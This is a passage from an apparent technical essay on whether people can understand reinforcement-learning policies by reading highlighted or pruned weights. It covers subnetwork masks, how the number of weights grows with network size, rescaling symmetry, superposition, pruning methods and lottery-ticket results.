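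The one-hot encoding also affects the tests on other tasks. In MiniGrid, most subnetworks did best on the colour Liu and colleagues had derived them for. But a subnetwork for red has probably lost the connections from the one-hot input for purple. An agent using it cannot tell that it should look for purple, so it would do badly even if the weights for reaching red and purple objects were identical.

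The 33 task-specific weights elsewhere in the network would be better evidence of specialised processing, but they could be due to chance. Csordás and colleagues trained pairs of masks for the same image task and found that, on average, 93.26% of the weights in at least one mask were in both. About 7% therefore differed even though the task was the same. In HoloOcean, the masks for all the species together differ on less than 2% of the kept weights. This comparison is rough because the networks and training methods differ. Training several masks for the same species would show whether the same 33 weights recur, but Liu and colleagues do not report doing this.

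### Selecting weights can create a skill

A subnetwork that performs a task may not perform it the way the full network does. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, trained masks over networks with random, untrained weights. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, their method reached 82.7% accuracy with about 19% of the weights, while random masks scored about 9%. The skill came entirely from choosing which weights to keep.

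A trained Q-network is a different case, and the loss pushes the subnetwork to match the original's Q-values. The subnetwork could still match them through a different calculation. Csordás and colleagues checked for this by masking only about half of each network, either the layers near the input or those near the output. If masking had changed the calculation, the masked and unmasked halves should no longer have worked together. Accuracy fell only a little in almost every case. The exception was a very large network for the double-addition task, which may have combined several ways of computing the same answer. Liu and colleagues did not report a similar check.

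When a network has redundant routes, a mask may pick out only one of several groups of weights that could each do the task. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) addresses this with a third loss term, completeness, which trains the mask so that the left-out weights perform poorly on the task. The loss for the underwater network has no such term. A simple test would be to run the 7,859 removed weights as a network of their own, which should fail at the task if the mask has captured all of the groups.

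*How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) stores several policies in one frozen network by using masks, which turn each weight on or off according to the sign of its score. In the experiments, changes in the agent's actions did not match changes in its average return, which the paper interprets as an indication of redundant behaviour. A subnetwork could therefore have the same return as the full network but act differently.

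### A weak policy and a missing ablation

Liu and colleagues judged the subnetworks by their returns. In MiniGrid, the subnetworks for red and purple lost very little return on their own tasks, while the one for blue did worse and was less consistent. They describe the MiniGrid network as trained on red, blue, purple and grey, but Laux and colleagues trained theirs on red, green, yellow and grey and held back blue and purple for testing. If Liu and colleagues used the published network, the agent had never practised looking for blue or purple. That might explain the poor result for blue, but not the good one for purple.

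The HoloOcean result is harder to interpret because the full network was not very good. Liu and colleagues say that it tended towards a suboptimal policy and performed about equally on every task. The subnetworks kept that level of performance, but a weak policy is easy to preserve. Performance on other species did not drop much either, although the masks should have cut the switches for those species. This suggests that the vehicle's success depended little on its instructions, even if the switches changed the Q-values. The policy's weakness may also have inflated the 98.23% figure, since Csordás and colleagues found that networks tend to share more weights when they underfit their task.

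An ablation, which removes part of a network to see what stops working, would test the role of the task inputs directly. Liu and colleagues propose, as future work, deleting random connections from the task inputs in the original network. A convincing experiment would also delete an equal number of other weights for comparison. MiniGrid is the better place to try this because its agent behaves differently for different colours. If deleting the connections from the red switch made the agent collect the wrong objects while still moving around competently, that would show what those weights do.

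## Why a small fraction of the weights is still too much to read

The 227 task-specific weights in the underwater network would fit on one printed page. But that network is small by current standards, and the same percentage of a larger network would be a much longer list. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls it intractable to track and explain every parameter of a deep network. Highlighting is meant to make the job manageable by reducing the number of weights to read. It can fail because the selection is still too long, or because a person could not make sense of the selected weights even with unlimited time.

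### From a thousand weights to billions

Agents that receive a short list of numbers about their surroundings tend to have small networks. Soligo and colleagues trained grid-world agents with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, connected by 1,024 weights. In *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, Weihing and Eivazi (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle or itself. Its policy has three hidden layers of 256 neurons each, connected by 131,072 weights.

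Studies of scaling use much larger networks. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) covers Q-networks up to 4,096 neurons wide. A single layer connecting 4,096 neurons to another 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the smallest network has 2.39 million parameters. Extra depth alone brings this to 4.50 million, extra width alone to 27.70 million, and both together to 80.15 million. These counts cover only the fully connected layers, not the convolutional layers that process the screen image first.

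In agents that play from images, many weights sit where these two parts meet. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar and Castro, 2025) gives the number of these weights as H × W × C × n, where H and W are the height and width of the grid that the convolutional layers produce, C is the number of values at each grid position, and n is the number of neurons in the next layer. With an 11 × 11 grid, 32 values per position and 512 neurons (sizes chosen for illustration), this comes to almost two million weights. Each one multiplies a learned value at one place in the image rather than a named quantity such as tilt, so a reader would first have to find out what that value responds to.

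Robot policies built on language models are even larger. *π∗0.6* (2025) presents a vision-language-action policy that improves through reinforcement learning. The policy combines a 4-billion-parameter model for images and text with an 860-million-parameter network that produces the movements. The openly available policy OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, according to *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026).

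*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) connected a 552-billion-parameter model to a network that outputs robot movements. Many other robot policies still use models of about 2 billion parameters. In simulated tests with altered objects and scenes, the new policy succeeded 45.1% of the time, compared with at most 31.3% for versions built on smaller models.

This policy learned from demonstrations, not reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues kept the large model frozen, so training changed none of its 552 billion parameters. A diagram of weight changes like REVEAL-IT's would leave that whole model blank, even though it processes everything the robot's cameras record.

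The table applies 1.45% to each network size as an illustration. In the underwater network, 1.45% of the weights kept by at least one mask were task-specific. The counts for the grid-world agent, household agent and robot arm include only the weights between hidden layers. A working year is 250 eight-hour days.

| Policy | Weights or parameters | 1.45% of them | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|---|
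| Grid-world agent, 2 layers of 32 | 1,024 | 15 | 15 seconds |
| REVEAL-IT's household agent, 4 layers of 64 | 12,288 | 178 | 3 minutes |
| Underwater vehicle, 2 layers of 128 | 23,552 | 342 | 6 minutes |
| Robot arm, 3 layers of 256 | 131,072 | 1,901 | 32 minutes |
| Smallest network in the 2025 scaling study | 2.39 million | 34,655 | 9.6 hours |
| Largest network in the same study | 80.15 million | 1.16 million | 40 eight-hour days |
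| Robot policy improved by reinforcement learning | 4.86 billion | 70.5 million | 10 working years |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | 101.5 million | 14 working years |
| Frozen model in the largest robot policy | 552 billion | 8.0 billion | 1,100 working years |

A person can look at a number in one second but needs longer to work out what it does. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, some people needed more than half an hour for a network with fewer than thirty weights, which is over a minute per weight. At a minute each, the 178 weights would take about three hours and the 1.16 million almost ten working years.

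A wider network could have a smaller share of task-specific weights and still have more of them. Most of the underwater network's task-specific weights lead out of its seven task inputs. The number of weights from these inputs grows in proportion to the width of the hidden layers, while the number of weights between the hidden layers grows with the square of the width. If both hidden layers had 4,096 neurons instead of 128, and the same 22% of the task-input weights were task-specific, their share of the network would fall from 0.8% to 0.04%, but their number would rise from 194 to about 6,200.

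### Weights that matter only together

A patient reader could get through the list for the smaller networks in the table. But a list presents the weights one at a time, so it doesn't show how the network uses them together.

The pole-balancing network shows how this can mislead. In its first example, the pole leans right, pushing right scores 0.7 and pushing left scores −0.6. Deleting only the weight from h₁ to "right" lowers the score for right to −0.1, still above −0.6. Deleting only the weight from h₁ to "left" raises the score for left to 0.2, still below 0.7. The cart goes right in both cases, so deleting one weight at a time would make both weights seem unimportant to the decision. Deleting both gives right a score of −0.1 and left a score of 0.2, so the cart goes left, which is the wrong way.

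Adding up the separate effects of deleting weights can also overstate their combined effect. Deleting the weight from tilt to h₁ lowers the score for "right" by 0.8, and so does deleting the weight from h₁ to "right". Deleting both still lowers the score by only 0.8, because the two weights lie on the same route and the sum of 1.6 counts that route twice.

A set of n weights contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 178 weights in the household agent's row form 15,753 pairs and 924,176 groups of three. These counts exclude any pair with an unselected weight, such as the pair of weights into the two scores above, neither of which would have been selected. All 12,288 weights form about 75 million pairs.

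Most pairs of weights probably have no noticeable joint effect, and a computer could test every pair in a network of this size. Learned masks also take combinations into account, because they are trained on the performance of the whole subnetwork. But a reader would need to know which weights in the mask work together, and the mask does not show that.

### One policy with different large weights

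Many highlighting methods favour large weights or large changes, but in a ReLU network the size of a weight is partly arbitrary. For any positive number a, ReLU(a × z) equals a × ReLU(z). So multiplying all the weights into a hidden neuron, and its bias, by a and dividing all the weights out of it by a doesn't change the output, as in the earlier example with a factor of 2. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) calls this neuron-wise rescaling.

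The table shows the pole network in three versions, with h₁ rescaled by 10 in one and by 0.1 in another.

| Connection | Original | h₁ rescaled by 10 | h₁ rescaled by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt to h₁ | 2 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Swing speed to h₁ | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| h₁ to left | −1 | −0.1 | −10 |
| h₁ to right | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Tilt to h₂ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swing speed to h₂ | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| h₂ to left | 2 | 2 | 2 |
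| h₂ to right | −1 | −1 | −1 |

All three versions give the same scores in every state. In the first pole example, rescaling by 10 raises the activation of h₁ from 0.8 to 8, and the score for right is still 0.1 × 8 − 0.1 = 0.7. But the three largest weights differ between versions. In the original, they are swing speed to h₂, tilt to h₁ and h₂ to left. In the second version, they include both weights into h₁, and in the third, both weights out of h₁. A person who saw only the three largest weights would form a different idea of the policy from each version. Every hidden neuron has its own scale factor a, so a policy with two hidden layers of 128 neurons has 256 of these arbitrary scales.

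Rankings of neurons have the same weakness. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling can put neurons in any order when they are ranked by the variance of their activations. Rescaling h₁ by 10 multiplies its variance by 100. The paper corrects for this by multiplying each neuron's variance by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. For h₁, that sum falls from 2 to 0.02, which cancels the increase.

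*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) proposes a score for single weights based on whole paths through the network. The weights on the path from tilt through h₁ to "right" multiply to 2 × 1 = 2, and the product is the same in the other versions (20 × 0.1 and 0.2 × 10). Image classifiers pruned by this score were as accurate as those pruned by weight size. Training therefore probably does not leave scales as lopsided as those in the table, and a weight's size is still a rough guide to its importance.

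Masks like those of Liu and colleagues avoid the problem because a weight set to zero stays zero at any scale, so removing it has the same effect in every version of the network.

*Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) describes another symmetry, in which two neurons in the same layer can swap places, along with their weights, without changing the output. A neuron's position within its layer therefore means nothing, and knowing what neuron 17 does in one agent doesn't help you understand neuron 17 in another.

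### One weight with several uses

A further obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several of them. Suppose two neurons have to represent three features: a wall ahead, a key in view and an open door. The neurons have no ReLU, so their values can be negative. They could use these patterns:

wall = (1, 0)

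key = (−0.5, 0.87)

door = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron can detect a feature by using that feature's pattern as its incoming weights. When only the wall is present, the wall detector's sum is 1, while the key and door detectors' sums are −0.5, which their ReLUs turn into zero. When the wall and the key are present together, the two neurons hold (0.5, 0.87), so the wall and key detectors give 0.5 each and the door detector gives zero. These signals are weaker but usable, so the arrangement works well for features that rarely occur together.

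All three features use the first neuron, so any weight leading into it can affect how the network represents a wall, a key and a door. No single name would describe such a weight correctly, however long a person studied it.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how often a single weight has one describable use, though in language models rather than policies. For each weight in their sample, a program set the weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters. For example, one weight in a model trained on computer code was said to matter when the current word is "import" or "from".

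The program tested each rule by deleting the weight and then restoring it only where the rule applied. Recovery is the share of the deletion's effect on prediction error that this undoes. Inverse is the share undone by restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply. The score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

If deleting a weight raises the error by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies removes 0.0008 of that increase, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply removes 0.0001, inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half the text.

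Two of the four models were sparse, meaning training had set about 98% or 99% of their weights to zero. The other two were ordinary dense models. The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, computer code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
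| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the dense Pythia model, 12% of the weights seemed to have a clear use on the original text, but hardly any of the rules describing those uses held up elsewhere. A person who explains a highlighted weight after watching a few episodes could likewise find a convincing pattern that does not last. Reinforcement learning also usually uses dense networks. Among the weights with the largest effects, which a highlighting method would presumably choose, at most about 3% in the dense models had a rule that held up. At that rate, no more than five or six of the household agent's 178 weights would have a reliable description.

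Policies could do better or worse than this. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules could refer only to nearby pieces of text, so some weights with a subtler use will have failed. The pass rate also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the order of the four models stayed the same. A control policy with eight named inputs may have fewer features to fit in than a language model does. But even a rule that passes explains only when a weight matters, not what it does then. The study needed an automated method because even a sparse model has tens of thousands of non-zero weights.

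### Several masks for one policy

A reader of highlighted weights also has to assume that the selection is special. In the pole network, a mask could keep only four weights and still match the full network's choice in both examples. The four are tilt to h₁ (2), swing speed to h₂ (−3), h₁ to left (−1) and h₂ to right (−1). In the first example, h₁ is then 1.0 and h₂ is 0.6, so left scores −1.0, right −0.6, and the cart goes right. In the second, h₁ is 0.2 and h₂ is 1.5, so left scores −0.2, right −1.5, and the cart goes left.

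Another mask could keep the weight from h₁ to right instead of the one from h₁ to left. The score for left is then always zero, and right scores 0.4 in the first example and −1.3 in the second, so the choices are the same again. The two subnetworks agree in every possible state, because the score for right exceeds the score for left by h₁ − h₂ in both. But someone reading the first might conclude that a lean to the right counts against pushing left, and someone reading the second that it counts in favour of pushing right. Both are true of the full network, and a method that compares only actions could return either mask.

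The masks for the underwater vehicle had to reproduce Q-values, which would rule out some of these alternatives. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge earlier research suggesting that one model can contain several subnetworks that perform well.

Experiments with sparse training also suggest that the choice of weights is often flexible. Sokar and Castro removed 90% of the weights where the convolutional and fully connected layers of an Atari agent meet. They compared gradual removal of small weights, a sparse pattern that shifts during training, and a sparse pattern fixed at the start. All three helped a widened agent perform better. The fixed pattern was set before the agent had learned anything, and training adapted the remaining weights to it. This shows that an agent can learn a good policy with quite different sets of connections, though it does not prove that several masks would fit a network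 after training.

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found something similar in language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Training succeeded even when it updated only a randomly chosen set of weights in each layer. A diagram of the weight changes would highlight whichever weights had been chosen, and a second random choice would produce a different diagram for much the same skill. Ordinary training updates all the weights, but this result is a reason to doubt that the weights that change most are the only ones that could have produced the skill.

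### Keeping the picture small

A designer can avoid long lists by showing a fixed number of weights, as REVEAL-IT does in effect with its eight-neuron figure. The picture stays readable at any network size, but it may no longer describe the policy.

Suppose the pole network's diagram has room for only the three largest weights, which connect swing speed to h₂, tilt to h₁, and h₂ to left. If the other weights are set to zero, h₁ cannot affect either action. The score for right is then always zero and the score for left is never negative, so right never scores higher than left. In the first example, left scores 1.2 and the cart goes the wrong way.

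The four-weight masks above do better because their weights were chosen for their joint effect, but they also fail in states outside the two examples. When the pole leans left and is not moving (x₁ = −0.5, x₂ = 0), the full network gives left a score of 1.0 and right a score of −0.5. Both four-weight subnetworks give each action a score of zero, so the actions tie.

The gap between a diagram with a fixed number of weights and the full policy is likely to widen as networks grow. Sixteen weights are 0.13% of the household agent's 12,288 and 0.00002% of 80.15 million. A few weights could still be enough if they determined nearly all of the network's actions. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2024 finding that up to 95% of parameters can be removed after training with almost no loss of performance, but 5% of the paper's own largest network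 would still be 4 million parameters. A diagram with a fixed number of weights should at least state how often those weights alone produce the same action as the full policy, so that readers can judge how much accuracy the simplification loses.

### Reading where the weights attach

Another way to shorten a list of weights is to summarise it in a sentence anyone can understand. Liu and colleagues, for example, reported that about 85% of the task-specific weights lead out of the task inputs. They also noticed that the masks had nearly emptied several rows and columns of the weight matrices, which suggests that the corresponding neurons contribute little.

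Both findings are readable because they are about groups. A reader can follow the first without knowing whether one of the 194 task-input weights is 0.3 or −0.7, and the second is about neurons. Highlighting was useful because it helped the researchers find the groups, but a person ends up reading a count and a label.

Most weights don't connect to anything with a name. In the underwater network, 6,528 weights start from a named input and 640 lead to a named action. The other 16,384, or 70%, connect one unnamed hidden neuron to another. If both hidden layers had 4,096 neurons, 99% of the weights would be of this kind, and describing where one attaches would give only two neuron numbers. Summarizing the middle of a network requires some other way to form groups and find out what they do.

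### What readers can manage

Human memory makes this harder. By an old estimate, people can hold about seven items in mind at a time, so they would have to read 178 weights in 26 batches and could easily miss how two weights in different batches work together. They could remember a batch of seven weights as a single chunk only after working out what the seven do together.

Experiments also suggest that larger models and diagrams are harder to understand. Slack and colleagues found that people's accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic operations in a model rose. In the diagram study by Yoghourdjian and colleagues, participants failed most trials with 50 nodes and six connections per node. But the first study used small classifiers and the second used abstract diagrams, so neither measured how well people understand an agent that acts over time.

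No published experiment seems to have given people highlighted policy weights and measured what they learned, though one would not be hard to run. Groups of engineers could receive 8, 30 or 178 highlighted weights from the same agent and try to predict its actions in new states. Another group would receive randomly chosen weights, to test whether the selection helps, and another would see only recordings of the agent. Without such a test, the case against reading weights depends on arithmetic, the ambiguities above and results from other kinds of model. That case is strong for networks with millions of weights but much weaker for networks with a few hundred.

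The smallest policies may avoid most of these problems. A lander policy with two hidden layers of 32 neurons has 1,408 weights, and 1.45% of them is 20 weights, which form 190 pairs. An engineer could look at each weight, check the pairs with a short program and multiply weights along paths to cancel any rescaling. Superposition could remain, however, because features are more likely to share neurons when a network has fewer of them.

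## Making the network small enough to read

If an engineer can make sense of a policy with a few dozen weights, one solution is to build policies of that size. Pruning permanently removes weights from a larger network, and the smaller network then controls the agent. The remaining weights are therefore a complete and faithful account of the agent that runs. Most pruning research aims to save memory and computing time, so papers usually report the share of weights removed, but someone who wants to read the network needs to know how many are left.

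### Removing the smallest weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Removing them all at once after training can ruin a policy: with only its three largest weights, the pole network pushed the cart the wrong way. Gradual pruning makes the cuts during training, so the other weights can adjust. Graesser, Evci and colleagues (2022), in *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied one such schedule to game-playing agents and simulated robots. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, use the same one:

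s = s_F × [1 − (1 − p)³]

Here s is the share of weights removed so far and s_F is the final share. The value p rises from 0 to 1 over the pruning period, which starts 20% of the way through training and ends at 80%. With a final share of 95%, the schedule removes 55% of the weights in the first quarter of that period and 83% by the halfway point. The remaining weights then train without further pruning for the last fifth of the run.

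### Charging for each weight

Another approach adds a penalty to the training loss. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values:

total loss = original loss + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The L1 penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force λ, whether the weight is 3 or 0.03. A weight stays away from zero only if moving it away from zero lowers the original loss at a rate of at least λ. A penalty on squared weights pulls less as a weight shrinks, so it tends to leave many small weights. Even with L1, training changes weights in finite steps, so they may never land exactly on zero. *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore describes removing the smallest weights at the end.

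The L1 penalty also shrinks weights that the policy needs. An L0 penalty avoids this by adding the same amount to the training loss for every non-zero weight, whatever its size. *Optimal Policy Sparsification and Low Rank Decomposition for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goddla, 2024) multiplies each weight by a gate between 0 and 1. The program draws each gate's value at random, stretches it slightly beyond that range and clips it back, so many gates land exactly on 0 or 1. The penalty adds up the gates' probabilities of being above zero, and training adjusts those probabilities.

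Goddla's best policies lost between 24% and 53% of their weights on three small control tasks and 93% on Super Mario Bros. A policy for a simulated surgical robot lost 36%. Its actor's hidden layers are the same size as those in the robot arm's network from the previous section. If the cuts were spread evenly, about 84,000 of the 131,072 weights between those layers remain.

A designer can also replace the policy network with a simpler formula. *HypEMBER* (2026) describes a policy that is a weighted sum of products of the inputs, such as x₁²x₂, with a sparsity penalty that limits the number of terms. Eight inputs give 165 possible terms of degree three or less, counting the constant. The policy has no hidden neurons, so each remaining weight applies to a combination of named quantities. The critics are still ordinary deep networks, but they are needed only for training.

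### Starting with a sparse network

Sparse training leaves out most of a network's connections from the start. The static version keeps the same randomly chosen connections throughout training. Graesser and colleagues also tested two methods that regularly replace the connections with the smallest weights. One method chooses the new connections at random, and the other chooses them by gradient size.

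Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the static version. The share removed from a layer with n inputs and m outputs scales with

1 − (n + m) / (n × m)

so the number of weights kept is proportional to n + m. A layer connecting 512 neurons to 512 others keeps less than twice as many weights as one connecting 64 to 512, although it starts with eight times as many.

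Graesser and colleagues found that sparse networks almost always perform better than dense ones with the same number of parameters. Someone willing to read 500 weights would therefore probably get a better agent from a sparse network than from a narrow dense one. But the connections in a static sparse network are chosen at random, so only the values of the weights contain information about the task.

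### A planning policy with eight parameters

A sparsity penalty has produced a policy that a person can simulate, though in automated planning rather than reinforcement learning. In *ASNets*, Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues (2019) train action schema networks to choose actions in planning problems. The layers alternate between modules for actions and modules for facts that can be true or false. A fact connects to an action only if the action requires or changes it. Modules of the same type share weights within each layer, so the same small set of weights works on a problem of any size.

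In the Triangle Tireworld problem, a car crosses a triangular road map to reach a goal. It may get a flat tyre on the way, so the safe route follows the outer edge of the triangle, where the spares are. The usual network for this problem has 7,634 parameters, which Toyer and colleagues consider far too many for a person to track. They trained it to imitate a conventional planner on small maps because learning by trial and error was too inefficient.

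They then retrained it with an L1 penalty (λ = 0.01) for eight hours instead of two. Only eight parameters remained above or below zero. With the modules renamed for clarity, this is the entire policy:

spare(x) = 0.81 × 15.76 + 0.02 if place x has a spare tyre, and 0.02 if it doesn't

road(x → y) = 0.46 × spare(y)

place(x) = 0.35 × spare(x) + 0.44 × (highest road value out of x) + 6.45

score for driving from x to y = 1.12 × place(y)

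score for changing a tyre = 0

Suppose that place y has a spare and a road to another place with a spare. Then spare(y) is 12.79, the best road out of y is worth 5.88 and place(y) is 13.51, so driving to y scores 15.1. There are only four cases:

| Spare tyre at the destination | Another spare one road further on | Score for driving there |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15.1 |
| Yes | No | 12.2 |
| No | Yes | 10.1 |
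| No | No | 7.2 |

The car takes the available action with the highest score. The score is higher for a place that has a spare and leads to another, which keeps the car on the outer edge. Changing a tyre always scores less than driving, so the car does it only when a flat tyre makes driving impossible.

The equations also show where the policy would fail. None of the eight parameters depends on the goal, so the car reaches the goal only because the chain of spare tyres leads there. On a map where the chain led elsewhere, the car would follow it to the wrong place. The policy also can't account for used spares, because spare(x) depends only on where the spares were at the start. Someone who watched only successful trips could easily miss both weaknesses.

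Toyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a pizza delivery problem, in which the driver should pay every toll on the way to the customer and none on the way back. They trained ten networks and kept the sparsest one that solved the test problems, which has about 18 parameters. This network is much harder to read, and they needed about ten steps of algebra to prove that, after paying at one booth, the car drives on to the next instead of turning back. The proof reduces to comparing 0, for the unpaid booth ahead, with −1.10 − 0.61 = −1.71, for the paid booth behind. (The paper prints −2.81, an error that doesn't affect the result.) The proof covers one of several behaviours, and Toyer and colleagues invite the reader to check others.

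These two kinds of problem are also among the simplest studied. A network with a single fact layer solved every test problem of both kinds, but it solved none of 30 problems that involved rearranging stacks of blocks. The network is also easier to read because every module stands for a named action or fact.

### Inputs that a policy can do without

Research on lottery tickets applies repeated pruning to reinforcement learning itself. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network trains well because it happens to contain a small subnetwork with lucky starting values. To look for one, researchers train the network, remove the smallest 20% of its weights, reset the others to their starting values and train again. After k rounds, the share removed is

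1 − 0.8ᵏ

In *Playing the Lottery with Rewards and Multiple Languages*, Yu, Edunov and colleagues (2019) ran 20 rounds of pruning, which removed 98.8% of the weights. Their lander network had three hidden layers of 256 neurons and 134,144 weights, so about 1,550 were left. In the control tasks and many of the Atari games, subnetworks with the original starting values earned more reward than equally small ones with random starting values.

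To find out why these subnetworks do well, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shuffled the starting values among the surviving connections, and in another test shuffled the connections as well. In fully connected agents, shuffling the values alone made little difference, but shuffling the connections too hurt performance much more, so the pattern of connections mattered more than the starting values. The starting values mattered more in convolutional agents than in fully connected ones.

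The pattern was easiest to interpret at the input layer, where pruning had often removed every weight leading out of an input. The agent could still learn the task without receiving that input.

| Task | Inputs | Inputs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 4 | 2: the pole's angle and angular velocity |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) | 6 | 2: the angular velocities of the two parts |
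| Walker2D (a two-legged robot) | 22 | 11 |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 28 | 22 |

In a simplified Space Invaders, pruning kept only the enemy bullets about to hit the agent. In a simplified Breakout, it dropped the bottom row of the screen, because the game is already over when the ball gets there.

A person can understand these results without reading any weights. The Walker2D and Ant agents performed as well as their dense counterparts with about 10% of the weights. If the Walker2D agent had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the size Vischer and colleagues list for a related experiment, about 550 weights remained before the output layer. Working out what those weights do together would take a long time, but a person can easily check a list of 11 inputs.

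When pruning removes an input, an engineer can also make a claim that holds in every state, which a highlighted weight rarely allows. For example, the pruned Cart-Pole agent cannot use the cart's position directly, so it has no direct way to tell when the cart is nearing the end of its track, though other inputs can still carry some of the same information. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) combines pruning with formal checks to find inputs and connections that a policy can do without.

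However, the claim applies only to the pruned agent. The result shows that the task can be done without the cart's position, but the network trains again after every pruning round, so the original agent may have used the position. Anyone who wants to use the explanation therefore has to run the pruned agent.

Which inputs pruning removes also depends partly on the weights' starting values. A common way of setting these values gives smaller weights to layers with many inputs, so magnitude pruning removes more from those layers. This is an example of the rescaling problem described earlier. Vischer and colleagues found unnecessary inputs more reliably when they made the input layer's starting weights ten times smaller, but shrinking the weights further made pruning remove too much. They therefore checked the results by training agents on only the remaining inputs, and those agents learned successfully.

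### Sparse networks that are still enormous

Pruning to improve performance has different results. Obando-Ceron and colleagues made the convolutional layers of an Atari-playing DQN agent three times wider and pruned the network gradually. Removing 90% or 95% of the weights improved the agent's score by 33%, and removing 99% left it about the same. Wider networks performed better when pruned but worse otherwise.

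The surviving connections are less informative here than in the small control tasks. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues kept only those connections and retrained the network from its original starting values, the retrained network did worse than both the pruned and the unpruned agents. Pruning also reduced the number of inactive neurons, which probably helps the agent learn but leaves a reader with more active neurons to explain.

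Ma and colleagues found similar benefits even when they removed connections at random before training. They removed between 10% and 90% of the connections in two networks that control simulated humanoids and dogs. The large network, with about 109 million parameters, improved as they removed more, and its returns were up to 40% higher than the dense version's. The default network, with about 4.5 million parameters, improved slightly when they removed few connections and did much worse when they removed many.

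The table shows how many parameters would remain in these two networks and in two from the 2025 scaling study discussed earlier.

| Network | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default network, 4.5 million | 450,000 | 225,000 | 45,000 |
| Widened network in the scaling study, 27.7 million | 2.77 million | 1.39 million | 277,000 |
| Largest network in the scaling study, 80.15 million | 8.02 million | 4.01 million | 802,000 |
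| Large network, 109 million | 10.9 million | 5.45 million | 1.09 million |

The totals for the default and large networks include the critic, which the agent doesn't need after training. In Ma and colleagues' design, the critic is four times as wide as the actor and twice as deep, so it has roughly 4² × 2 = 32 times as many weights between hidden neurons. The actor in the large network may therefore have only about 3.3 million weights. Pruning 90% of them would still leave about 330,000.

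### Getting down to a few dozen weights

Such a network would need much heavier pruning to be readable. The planning network kept 8 of its 7,634 parameters, or about one in 950. The same reduction would still leave 84,000 weights in the network with 80.15 million. Getting below 100 weights by removing 20% at a time would take 61 rounds of training, and the agent would very probably stop working long before that. The default network of Ma and colleagues already did much worse with 450,000 parameters left, though choosing connections more carefully than at random might allow deeper cuts.

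Starting with a smaller network is more promising. Vischer and colleagues found that smaller dense networks could be pruned to fewer weights than larger ones and still perform well. They also found that agents trained to copy an expert tolerated more pruning than agents that learned from reward, probably because exploring a task takes extra capacity. Someone who wants a readable policy could therefore train a large agent, train a small network to copy it, and prune the copy. The pruned copy would need testing as a new policy.

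Some game-playing policies can be made this small. Soligo and colleagues trained a Pong policy with a penalty based on the distance between connected neurons, then pruned it to 37 parameters. The pruned policy had an average score of 21. Its six inputs are the positions of the paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. An agent that receives pixels as input would need many more weights to find the ball.

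Sparsity could still make a large network easier to study one behaviour at a time. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared sparse and dense language models that predicted text about equally well. On a set of simple tasks, the smallest subnetwork that could do each task was about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Removing that subnetwork severely damaged performance, so the model depended on it. This fits Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's finding that single weights have describable uses more often in sparse models.

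If policy networks behaved the same way, the 178 weights highlighted in the household agent would be reduced to about 11, which a person could study in an afternoon, and the 1.16 million in the largest network of the scaling study to about 72,000. Pruning can therefore produce a readable policy when the task needs only a few dozen weights and most of them connect to named inputs or actions. For agents that need hundreds of thousands of weights, pruning mainly reduces the computation needed to run the network, though a list of the inputs the network no longer uses may still be worth reading.

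## Grouping neurons into modules with a known function

A person might be able to understand a policy with hundreds of thousands of weights if its neurons fell into a few modules with known functions. A module is a group of neurons that connect strongly to one another and weakly to the rest of the network, and that serve a common function. Someone who knew every module's function could follow the policy's decisions at the level of modules, without reading the weights.

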